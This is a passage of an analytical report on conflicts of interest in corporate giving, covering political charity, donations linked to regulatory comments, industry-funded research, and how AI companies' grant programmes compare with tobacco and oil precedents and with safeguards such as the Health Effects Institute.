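Foundations gave more when the count rose. Their giving to a district also fell when its representative left Congress, then recovered as the successor gained seniority. Politicians like to claim credit for a new youth centre or housing project, so a donation can please them even if they receive none of the money. Gifts to education, human services and similar groups responded most, while gifts to environmental, health and arts groups showed no clear response.

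A nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive corporate foundation money as a nonprofit of similar size and type in the same state without one. In 2010, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman on the Financial Services Committee.

To estimate how much corporate charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues compared it with donations from companies' political action committees to candidates' campaigns. They assumed that all of this campaign money is political and that a useful committee seat raises campaign donations and politically motivated charity by the same percentage. They estimated that a 1% increase in the count of issues raised campaign donations by 0.637% and charitable giving in the district by 0.040%. If the political part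 of the charity also rose by 0.637%, it must have been 6.3% of the total (0.040 divided by 0.637).

Applied to the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014, this is $1.13 billion, or about two and a half times what their political action committees gave to candidates that year. The estimate is uncertain in several ways:

- The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7% to 10.4%.
- A less strict comparison gives 15.9%.
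- If committee seats matter twice as much for campaign donations as for charity, the share doubles to 12.6%.
- Foundations made only about $5.5 billion of the donations. The rest came straight from companies and is hard to trace, so nobody knows whether it was equally political.

A more detailed version of the test followed individual charities instead of whole districts, and its strictest form found no significant effect of location. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to companies switching between charities in the same district, which is plausible but hard to check. The study also can't show what the companies got in return. It is good evidence that some corporate charity has a political motive, but weaker evidence of how much does.

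### Nonprofits that comment after a donation

The same economists, joined by Brad Hackinen, studied what grant recipients do. American federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and consider them before making the rule final. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matches corporate foundations' grants to comments from 2003 to 2016.

Like the earlier study, this one compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. The two were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before. In the strictest version of the test, the increase was 46%, and donations made the year after the comments had no such association.

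The 76% increase is relative to the average for all possible pairs, only 0.175% of which commented on the same rule in an average year. A donation added 0.133 percentage points. But companies mostly give to groups that work on related issues, and the study's estimates imply that pairs with a recent donation commented together in roughly 1.3% of years. Relative to that higher rate, the donation itself accounts for an increase of only about a tenth. The timing is still hard to explain if donations have nothing to do with regulation.

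Next, they measured whether the comments became more alike. The method, latent semantic analysis, works in steps:

1. A program counts the words in each comment and gives more weight to words that appear in few other comments.
2. It combines words that tend to occur together, so that two comments can be similar without using identical terms.
3. Each comment becomes a list of numbers, which the program treats as an arrow pointing in some direction.
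4. The similarity of two comments is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.

For example, suppose that only two words matter and a bank's comment scores 3 for "deposit" and 1 for "paperwork". A charity's comment that scores 1 and 3 on the same words has a similarity of 0.6 to the bank's, while one that scores 2 and 1 has a similarity of 0.99.

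Comments were 4.7% of a standard deviation more similar after a recent donation. When the researchers compared each pair only with itself, the figure was 6.1%, but it was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. An effect of this size would move an average pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd.

Because similar words can also express opposite views, the researchers scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that donations went to nonprofits that disagreed with the company. But they also found no sign that the company's and nonprofit's comments became closer in tone after a donation, as one might expect if money were changing the nonprofits' positions. The evidence that money affects whether a group comments is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects what the group writes.

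### Why this could mislead a regulator

A regulator expects a bank to oppose a costly banking rule, so the regulator learns little from the bank's comment. The same objection from a housing charity is more persuasive because the charity seems to have no stake in the bank's profits. If the bank funds the charity and the regulator doesn't know, the regulator may count one interest as two independent opinions.

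Bertrand and colleagues describe two ways corporate donations could lead to nonprofit comments that favour the donor. Nonprofits might change their comments for money, or companies might fund groups that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment. In their example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing. The next year, both argued that a proposed mortgage rule would stop people from getting home loans. Greenlining may well have believed this, since its purpose is to help poorer families buy homes.

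Even under the second, more innocent explanation, a charity's comment can mislead a regulator without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule is harmful. A charity that studies the rule will oppose it 60% of the time if it is harmful and 20% of the time if it isn't. If a charity chosen at random opposes the rule, the regulator should raise that estimate to 75%. But if a company can look at ten such charities and pay for a comment from one that opposes the rule, it will almost always find one if the rule is harmful, and 89% of the time if it isn't. A regulator who knew this would raise the estimate only to 53%.

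Companies appear to get some benefit. When a recent recipient of a company's money also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. At agencies that often name commenters, the discussion cited the company 33% more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending didn't change these results. However, an agency might repeat a company's argument in order to reject it, so the results show only that agencies paid attention to the companies' comments, not that they changed the rules.

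Bertrand and colleagues also didn't test what regulators know. They infer that regulators are often unaware of the grants, because finding them means searching tax returns. Some of their cases support this. When AT&T wanted to buy its rival T-Mobile, AT&T Foundation grantees, including a homeless shelter in Louisiana, wrote to the regulator in support, and none mentioned the money. An executive at the chemical company Monsanto wrote that, when outside groups defended its weedkiller, the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

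Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. The economists acknowledge in ProMarket that donations may sometimes be meant to silence opponents, but their data on comments can't distinguish a charity that stayed silent about a rule it would have opposed from one that never cared about the rule.

### Sponsored drug and device studies

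Medicine has by far the most evidence on sponsored research, because researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions and named their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies paid for by drug and device companies with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

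Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would report favourable results and 67 would draw favourable conclusions. Barnes and Bero found a much larger gap in reviews of passive smoking. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. It could not tell whether sponsored studies played down side effects, because only four papers covered the question and their findings differed widely.

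Sponsored studies did not use worse methods by the usual measures, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Yet their conclusions matched their results 17% less often. Some of the bias therefore seems to come from how researchers interpret their findings, and some may come from their earlier choice of what to compare. A company could run a flawless trial comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI company could test its tutoring software against no tutoring instead of a human tutor, and honestly report a large benefit.

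Selection could explain part of the gap, because companies probably pay for trials of products they expect to work. It might also help explain why results so often favour sponsors in newer trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Mixed funding may reduce bias slightly, but different kinds of trial may also attract different funders.

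The link between sponsorship and favourable results seems to depend heavily on the type of study. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, pooled medical reviews published between 1998 and 2023. Among observational studies, which analyse what happened without assigning anyone to a treatment, the odds of a significant result that suited the sponsor were 22.4 times as high in sponsored studies as in others. If independent studies got such a result half the time, sponsored ones would get it about 96% of the time. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, probably because researchers have fewer choices to make once the data arrive. If economics works the same way, the randomised trials that Anthropic wants to fund should be more trustworthy than company-funded analyses of how people use a chatbot.

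Much less is known about economics. Barrios and colleagues found only two studies that used observational data to measure the effect of conflicts of interest in the field, and both concerned public bodies. Papers with government funding tended to find that public spending does more for the economy than other papers did. Papers by central bank staff found larger benefits from the banks' own bond-buying programmes.

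### How much trust a disclosed conflict costs

Barrios and colleagues also surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans. Each person read short descriptions of nine research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned a randomly chosen fact about the author or the data and reported how it affected their belief. Conflicts of interest reduced trust by 28% on average, though some facts raised it:

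| What readers learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |
| The data are public | +4% |
| The result fits the author's politics | −17% |
| The data are proprietary | −20% |
| The data are private and the result suits the company that supplied them | −27% |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
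| The company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper | −52% |

A $1 million consulting fee reduced trust in an economist by only seven percentage points more than a $10,000 fee. This supports Matias and Epps's warning about small grants for research on AI's harms, because the smaller fee caused most of the loss of trust that the larger one did. Financial conflicts of all kinds, including research grants, reduced trust by an average of 27%, so a grant probably reduces trust less than a consulting fee does.

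A company's right to review a paper affects readers' trust more than its money does. Readers who distrust a paper because a company could review it won't be reassured if the company says it changed nothing, because they can't check. The outside economists in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, which has an internal review, may therefore lose a lot of credibility unless OpenAI publishes a contract that limits the review to privacy.

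The 28% fall understates how much less readers value a conflicted paper, because they already suspect some conflicts before disclosure. Suppose readers give a paper with no conflict a score of 100 and a conflicted one 61, and assume that 39% of papers are conflicted, the share the researchers found in a leading economics journal. They then give a paper of unknown status an average score of about 85. Disclosing a conflict lowers that to 61, a fall of 28%, although the conflicted paper scores 39% less than one with no conflict. Barrios and colleagues find the same 39% reduction with a fuller model, and a 58% reduction for papers that use private data with a right to review.

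Honest researchers without conflicts also lose in this example, because readers give their papers 85 instead of 100 unless the researchers can show they are independent. Disclosure rules don't seem to solve this at present, since only 2% of the economists surveyed thought their profession discloses conflicts properly.

The survey measured what people think of conflicts, not how biased the research is. People who rate a finding and are then immediately told about a consulting fee can guess that the researchers expect the fee to matter, which may exaggerate the effect. Leuz and colleagues found a smaller effect when they studied real decisions. Disclosing a conflict made a medical paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important research for family doctors.

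### What carries over to small groups with unrestricted grants

None of these studies tested unrestricted grants separately. The tax data behind the two donation studies list each grant's amount and recipient, but not its terms. Bertrand and colleagues describe one gift that supposedly had no strings attached, $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, and later called the evidence "unclear". It evidently still had a reason to please the donor even though it could spend the money as it liked, but one case can't show how common this is.

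For most small groups, influence over federal rules is a minor concern. Of the 212,797 organisations that received corporate foundation grants between 2001 and 2016, 11,002, or about 5%, commented on a federal rule in the years studied. At that rate, about 20 of the 377 grants from OpenAI's People-First AI Fund would have gone to groups that comment. A tenants' group or food bank is more likely to speak at a city or state hearing, which the study didn't cover. The link between donations and comments was stronger for companies in concentrated industries, and AI is one. But the link was weaker under Republican presidents, so it might be modest at the federal level for now.

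The findings on committee seats may apply more directly, because they don't depend on the charity doing anything beyond its usual work. A youth orchestra can please its representative simply by performing, and unrestricted money supports that as well as any other kind. This would not bias the orchestra, but a better orchestra in a district less useful to the donor might not get funded. The results on sponsored trials and on trust in papers are highly relevant to economists who take AI companies' money, but much less so to community groups, which mostly don't publish studies.

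Outsiders could apply the methods of the donation studies to the grants listed in the OpenAI Foundation's tax returns. They could check whether its grants follow politicians who join committees that oversee AI, and whether recipients begin to comment on the same rules as OpenAI. A clear answer would take years, since the donation studies used hundreds of foundations and more than a decade of records. These tests are harder to apply to money that Anthropic gives directly, which leaves no such public record.

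## The conflicts of interest compared, and rules that limit them

The AI companies' programmes differ from one another about as much as they differ from the older ones. For example, Google.org lets an outside body choose its European recipients, while Anthropic chooses its own recipients, much as the oil industry did when it commissioned economists.

| Programme | Who decides on grants | What the money is for | Who controls data and publication | How dependent recipients are | Is intent documented? |
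|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's People-First AI Fund | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Any lawful work | Recipients | 2–39% of a year's budget at the first-round average | Public statements only |
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | OpenAI | One approved project | OpenAI approves the data and has a review process | Slightly for cash, heavily for data | Public statements only |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic | Large trials and pilots | Research agenda doesn't specify | Probably heavily, if they hire staff for a trial | Public statements only |
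| Google.org's AI Opportunity Fund | Intermediaries in Europe and Asia-Pacific, Google.org in the US | AI training | Local trainers, partly using Google's courses | Varies widely | Public statements only |
| Teachers' union academy | Three AI companies fund one body | Training teachers to use AI | The union controls the courses | The union slightly, the academy heavily | Public statements only |
| Tobacco Institute's economists | The Institute and its organisers | Articles and testimony against cigarette taxes | The Institute's lawyers cleared articles | Slightly, as they had university posts | Yes, in internal files |
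| Tobacco money for unions and advocacy groups | The Institute and tobacco companies | Joint campaigns and running costs | Shared, as the Institute drafted some material | Nearly 15% of one group's budget | Yes, in internal files |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | The Foundation | Ending smoking, research on alternatives | The Foundation | Wholly, until 2023 | Only in its bylaws and contract |
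| Oil industry's cost studies | Trade and business groups | Estimates of what climate policy would cost | Consultants wrote them, funders publicised them | Unclear | Partly, in a later interview |
| University energy centres | Companies and universities | Research and general support | Usually the university, though some contracts gave outsiders control | About 15% of funding at Columbia's centre, 45% at MIT's | Partly, in correspondence |
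| Sierra Club's gas money | People and firms tied to Chesapeake Energy | A campaign against coal | The Club | About $6 per member a year | No |

"Public statements only" means that outsiders have not read the company's internal files, apart from occasional leaks. The intentions described in those files could be better or worse than the published ones.

### What the programmes have in common

In all three industries, the funded work tends to omit the topic that could most reduce the funder's sales. The oil industry's economists estimated what climate policy would cost but not what damage it would prevent. The tobacco industry funded arguments about who bears a cigarette tax, but not studies of how many smokers the tax would save. None of Anthropic's five research priorities or OpenAI's 14 policy projects tests a slower rollout of AI. The pattern is weaker for AI, because Anthropic's priorities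 include taxes that could reduce its sales.

The companies also gain goodwill while legislators are deciding how to regulate them. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that at the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The goodwill of a grantee such as a food bank is more useful to a company that the public distrusts. But the timing is weak evidence of motive, because the companies became rich just as legislators took an interest in them and would probably have started giving at about this time anyway.

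The small size of these sums relative to what the companies could lose is also weaker evidence of a political motive than it seems. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year. Suppose a law would cut those sales by a tenth for one year, and a fifth of the lost sales would have been profit. Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion, so its $200 million research fund would pay for itself only if it made the law 15 percentage points less likely. The tobacco economists' articles had to shift the odds by only 0.03 points to pay for themselves. If the AI law lasted ten years, the fund would still have to shift the odds by 1.5 points, about 50 times as much as the articles, so a company that only wanted influence could buy it more cheaply with newspaper articles than with trials of wage insurance.

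### Whether the differences would last

AI companies admit that their products may destroy jobs, whereas tobacco companies spent decades disputing that cigarettes caused disease. The closest precedents for the AI programmes are therefore more recent, from after companies had stopped denying the problem. Philip Morris International paid for a foundation whose stated goal was to end smoking, and BP sponsored research at Princeton on how to cut emissions. Some of the solutions covered by this work suited the companies' business. An AI company that warns of job losses and pays for AI training is doing something similar.

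Admitting the risk to jobs does AI companies little harm while their revenue is growing, and it may even help sales. If revenue fell because employers feared a backlash against layoffs, the same admission would do them much more harm. They couldn't take back what they have already published, but they could stop repeating it.

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have offered to fund research on taxing AI companies, which is a bigger difference, though it has a partial precedent. The Tobacco Institute helped Citizens for Tax Justice campaign for higher taxes on corporations in general, because the group also opposed cigarette taxes. An AI company could similarly prefer a tax on all capital gains to a tax on AI. Funding tax research is therefore most convincing when the taxes would fall mainly on the funder, as a token tax would.

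This difference might disappear in a bad year. Companies owe a tax on revenue even when they lose money. At a rate of 2%, it would have cost Anthropic $340 million in the third quarter of 2026, when it already had an operating loss. A company in worse shape would find such a tax harder to support and an unspent research pledge easier to cancel. Philip Morris International promised its foundation 12 years of payments and cut them after three. The amount of Anthropic's $200 million that reaches researchers before a downturn will therefore matter more than the size of the pledge.

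Nobody has found an AI company's plan to deceive the public about jobs. But the tobacco companies published their "Frank Statement" in 1954, and most of their files came out more than 40 years later, so anyone looking for a plan in 1960 would probably have found nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some AI company has such a plan, and a 20% chance that a leak or lawsuit would have revealed it by now. The lack of evidence would then lower the 10% estimate only to about 8%. A fall in income would make a plan more likely. The tobacco companies began funding research when science threatened their sales, and AI companies haven't faced a comparable threat yet.

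AI companies mostly give under their own names, which is a less discussed difference from the tobacco case. Readers of the tobacco economists' articles did not know who had paid for them, whereas a critic of Google.org's training courses can easily find out who funds them. Disclosing grants costs almost nothing, so companies could keep doing it in a downturn. However, a company that gives directly has no legal duty to publish its grants, and could stop announcing them if they became embarrassing.

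### Political spending by the same companies and their leaders

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, in two donations announced in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This restriction achieves less than it seems to, because Anthropic's funding for policy work lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action had passed nearly $10 million in one reporting period to an affiliated super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against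 candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

OpenAI had not given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign by June 2026, according to its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", as Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported. OpenAI calls this a personal donation, but it is hard to separate from the company. Brockman wrote in an internal message, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that the couple had no plans to donate more.

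The Brockmans had planned to give another $25 million, but NDTV Profit reported that Brockman backed out amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave, so the staff's objections probably mattered much more than their money.

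By the November elections, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their combined spending exceeds the $100 million that OpenAI's People-First AI Fund has awarded, although much of what they spent came from investors and other donors rather than AI companies. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, which also fund worker programmes, run their own political committees that donate to both parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

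Anthropic announced its second donation on 21 July, a day before it published its research agenda. The announcement lists policies on testing AI models, security and chip exports but does not mention job losses or taxes. Anthropic therefore seems to be spending its political money on safety and its research money on jobs. This split gives some protection to an economist whom Anthropic funds to study a token tax, because the results won't feed directly into a campaign Anthropic is funding. This split also means that none of the policies in the announcement would cost Anthropic money in the way a token tax would.

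Political spending by AI companies and their executives affects how legislators should read testimony from the community groups those companies fund. Suppose a housing charity supports a state law on AI safety. If it has an OpenAI grant, its testimony is good evidence of independence, because it conflicts with the cause that OpenAI's president has funded. Legislators may reasonably give the same testimony less weight if the charity has an Anthropic grant, since it matches Anthropic's own campaign. The charity could protect itself by publishing its position before it applies for the grant, or by asking for a contract that bars the funder from using its name in political advertising.

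Some politicians may think less of a group simply for taking AI money. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has urged Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires and said that progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "toxic". A charity isn't a candidate, but one that relies on progressive politicians might lose some of their trust by accepting an AI company's grant.

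Political rivalry between AI companies could also help recipients. Reuters noted that Amodei considers blocking state AI laws "too blunt", while a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future has run advertisements supporting a single national standard. A group that lost OpenAI's support by defending state laws might therefore interest Anthropic. The rivalry wouldn't help a group that opposed faster permits for data centres, because both companies want them.

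### How the conflicts differ between recipients

A community group may need to oppose an AI company only once in several years, perhaps when its city considers automating benefit decisions. Until then its conflict of interest has no visible effect, so a yearly check of the group's conduct would find nothing wrong. The group's freedom to object depends on how much of its budget the company provides at that point. A group that spends $600,000 a year could probably survive losing a $60,000 grant by leaving a post empty, but losing $300,000 might close it. Paying each grant in full at the start would help, because the company could then withhold only the next grant.

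A union's conflicts arise mainly in bargaining, where the union and the funder may want different things, and in projects on which the union's leaders have staked their reputations. Members of the American Federation of Teachers could reduce the second problem by setting aside enough dues to run the academy alone, so that the union's leaders could give up the companies' funding without having to close it.

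A training body's conflict of interest is easy to miss because the body and its funder both want more people to take courses, whether or not the courses raise pay. A guarantee of editorial freedom would do little about this. The funder would need to base later grants on trainees' earnings relative to a comparison group, not on enrolment.

For economists, access to data and the right to publish usually matter more than money. Their conflicts of interest also affect the most people, because a government might base a whole country's unemployment insurance on one estimate. A journalist with time to examine only one kind of agreement with an AI company would do best to choose the contracts of economists who use its data.

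### Paying jointly with government: the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 an American law required carmakers to test the health effects of exhaust fumes. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes the research of that period as "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides founded the Health Effects Institute, which Greenbaum later led, and have paid for it jointly since. It works like this:

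1. The sponsors help set priorities in a five-year plan.
2. The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on a board, which then appoints a research committee without asking them.
3. The research committee chooses studies by open competition.
4. A separate committee reviews every finished study and publishes a commentary with it.
5. Researchers must report all the analyses they performed, whatever the results.

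The EPA, industry and Congress all called for the institute's best-known work, a recheck of a Harvard study of air pollution and deaths in six cities. The institute's team had access to all the data. It found small errors but confirmed that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, a result carmakers would not have wanted.

This structure stops the companies from choosing recipients or suppressing results. It also makes self-censorship less likely, because a researcher's next grant depends on a committee of scientists. The sponsors still have some influence over the research questions, because they are consulted on the plan, and over the institute's survival, because they renew its funding every five years.

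Joint funding can also become lopsided. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records an award of $25 million for 2015–2020. The award for 2025–2030 is $15 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government grants. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that the EPA's grant for air-pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year. Industry gave about $5.3 million in both years, so its share of those two sources rose from 55% to 70%, although separate EPA contracts for energy research grew. Governments are not always neutral partners either. HigherGov lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the new award's goals.

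Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund could copy most of the Health Effects Institute's structure. Anthropic and several state labour departments could agree on a board, whose research committee would choose the trials. A state that wanted to know whether slower adoption saves jobs could press for the research plan to include that question, which nobody outside Anthropic can do now. The fund would have enough money, since spending its $200 million over ten years would provide $20 million a year, more than the Institute's total income of $13.3 million.

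The institute also takes no policy positions, because its board worried that people would see later results as support for positions it had already taken. Anthropic's fund, by contrast, will support research on policies the company has already proposed. A separate board would make results that favour those policies easier to believe.

The main obstacle is that Anthropic has little reason to give up control. The law required carmakers to test their products' effects on health, so a trusted institute was useful to them. No similar law requires AI companies to measure their products' effects on jobs.

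### Separating the charity from the company: California's health insurers

When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, each had to create one or more charities worth as much as the old nonprofit, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. The conversion of Blue Cross of California produced the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment, which received an initial $900 million. The Endowment soon made 147 grants worth $32 million, or about 3.6% of its initial funding. The OpenAI Foundation approved grants worth about 0.6% of its assets in eight months of 2026.

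California's rule on separation, as given in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), requires that the charity, its directors and its assets, including any shares in the insurer, be "independent of any influence or control" by the insurer. Such a charity can keep operating long after the deal that created it. The California Health Care Foundation's *30 Years of Impact* describes three decades of work, mostly for people on low incomes.

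Under separation, the company no longer chooses who is funded or which questions they study. A clinic that criticises the insurer need not fear that the insurer's managers will cancel its grant. The charity still depends partly on the insurer while it holds the insurer's shares. The rule doesn't cover anything the company later gives from its own budget, or help researchers who need the company's data.

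If the OpenAI Foundation copied this model in full, it would lose its say over how OpenAI builds AI, but it could copy the model in part. It could move a tenth of its $167 billion in assets to a new charity that has no directors or staff from OpenAI, and let that charity take over the People-First AI Fund. If the charity gave away 5% of those assets a year, it could award about $835 million annually, more than eight times what the fund has awarded so far. The Foundation could probably keep control of OpenAI, since its power to appoint the whole board doesn't come from its 26% stake alone. The new charity would need to sell its OpenAI shares gradually to stop depending on OpenAI's success.

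### Telling readers who paid: economists' disclosure rules

The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, adopted a disclosure rule in 2012. Authors must name whoever paid for a paper, as well as any interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years. They must also disclose support given as access to data, and whether anyone had the right to review the paper before its release.

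Disclosure prevents a company from secretly using an economist's reputation, as the Tobacco Institute did. It also gives companies a reason to give up their review rights, since Barrios and colleagues found that readers trusted a paper more when the company that supplied its data had given up the right to review it. But disclosure doesn't limit a company's choice of recipients and questions, and it can't reveal a study that an economist decided not to write. A researcher who received a small grant, such as $5,000 from OpenAI to study mental health, would have to disclose it in the resulting paper, but not necessarily in later ones.

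The rule applies to articles in the association's journals, so it is a poor fit for Google's Digital Futures Project, where many recipients are think tanks that publish their own reports and advise legislators directly. Google could require each recipient to state the size of the grant and any right of review on the first page of every report, and again when testifying. A legislator who asked the Urban Institute about data centres would then learn that Google funds it.

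This would still not show which proposals Google had turned down. A yearly list of the topics of rejected applications, without names, would let outsiders check whether studies of job losses were less likely to get money than studies of how to build data centres.

### Independence by permission: the 2020 Facebook election studies

In 2020 Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans during the presidential election. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project for three years and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. Meta paid the costs of the research, but the academics, some of them longstanding critics of the company, accepted no money from it. They registered their plans in advance and had the final say over methods,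 interpretation and wording.

Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and didn't think other projects should copy the arrangement. In a commentary quoted by Times Higher Education, he went further and wrote that independence by permission "is not independent at all". Meta kept several kinds of control:

- It refused to test new features that might have reduced polarisation.
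- It kept the raw data, because the academics had declined to become temporary employees.
- It didn't always volunteer what was possible. One team asked for data on who follows whom and did not get it. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data.
- It guided the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing first the ones that they expected to show the smallest effects.

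The last two may have innocent explanations. Wagner couldn't tell whether the exchange about network data was a misunderstanding, and the papers that came first were the easiest to analyse. But the order benefited Meta because the first headlines suggested that Facebook had done little harm to politics.

A more serious problem emerged later. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, point out that Facebook made significant changes to its algorithm during the study, which may have reduced polarising content. One experiment compared people whose posts were chosen by the usual algorithm with people who saw posts in chronological order. If the usual feed was less polarising than normal, the experiment could have made the algorithm look less harmful than it normally is. Registering the plan in advance could not prevent this, because the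 company controlled the product the academics were studying.

The safeguards therefore removed most of the academics' financial reasons to please Meta and gave the academics control of their conclusions. Meta still had influence over the questions, the data and the conditions of the experiment.

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange is better than the Meta project in one respect, because its economists analyse the usage data themselves. It is worse in two others, because they accept OpenAI's money and OpenAI has an internal review process. Three changes would deal with much of what went wrong at Meta:

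- OpenAI could publish a list of the kinds of data it holds, so that economists would know what to ask for.
- It could give them a dated record of changes to ChatGPT, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of a new model for a change in how people work.
- It could let an unpaid observer such as Wagner attend meetings and publish an account without OpenAI's approval.

Even with these changes, OpenAI could decline any project on layoffs, and only a law could remove that power. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data on certain risks. Heiss and Freiling cite early findings that many platforms interpret the rules narrowly and reject or delay applications without a clear reason. The act focuses on risks such as illegal content and harm to elections, not job losses. AI companies would probably resist a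 similar law on AI's economic effects in the same way, but an economist whom OpenAI turned down could at least complain to a regulator.
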